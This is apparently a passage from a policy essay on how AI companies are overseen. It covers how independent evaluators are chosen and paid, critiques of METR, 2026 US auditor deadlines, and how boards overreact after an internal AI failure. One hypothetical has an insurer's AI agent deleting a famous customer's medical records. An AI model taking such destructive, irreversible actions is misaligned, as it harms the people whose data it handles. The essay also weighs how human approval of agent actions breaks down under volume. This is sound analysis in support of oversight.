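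It is harder to settle who should choose and pay the evaluator. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers and that both sought considerable control over what those reviewers could publish. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is also paying the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, though Anthropic acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1bn in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

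A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that how auditors are paid greatly affects how honestly they report. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true readings were above it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved some factories to a system that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Rechecking may be less effective at keeping AI evaluators honest, because a judgement about a model's motives is harder to verify than a chimney's emissions.

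Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to laboratories and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The comparison with bank examiners fails on that last point, since a bank can't dismiss its examiners. But METR can be useful without the power to stop a model. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version as they had discussed.

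The US government has started to set dates for AI companies' safety measures. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight (Free Press Journal, *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, 2026). In December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company could meet the December deadline with a contract that lets its auditor see very little.

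### Overcorrecting after a scare

A vivid internal failure could lead a company to overcorrect. Suppose the insurer's agent deletes a famous customer's medical records, and the board raises the share of its $5m that goes to its own AI from 10% to 80%. With the losses in the earlier example, this change increases the expected loss from $9.0m to $11.6m.

People have died because of this kind of overreaction. After the September 11 attacks, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. Gigerenzer (2006) estimated that this caused about 1,500 additional road deaths within a year, but the figure depends on how much people would otherwise have driven.

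An alarmed board may also choose controls because they are easy to see. For example, it could announce that a person will approve everything its AI agent does. If the agent asks for approval 600 times in an eight-hour day, that person has 48 seconds for each request and will probably soon start approving them out of habit. If only 20 of those actions can't be undone, checking just those leaves 24 minutes for each. Checking only the irreversible actions would probably prevent more harm, even though it sounds weaker in a press release.

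Before paying for a control, a company can try it on the records of the failure that prompted it, as Anthropic did with one of its new monitors. It should also try the control on different failures, since the next one may not resemble the last. A board can also set an end date for emergency spending, perhaps six months away, after which managers have to justify it by the same measure as spending on outside threats. By then the near-miss reports may show whether the failure was typical.
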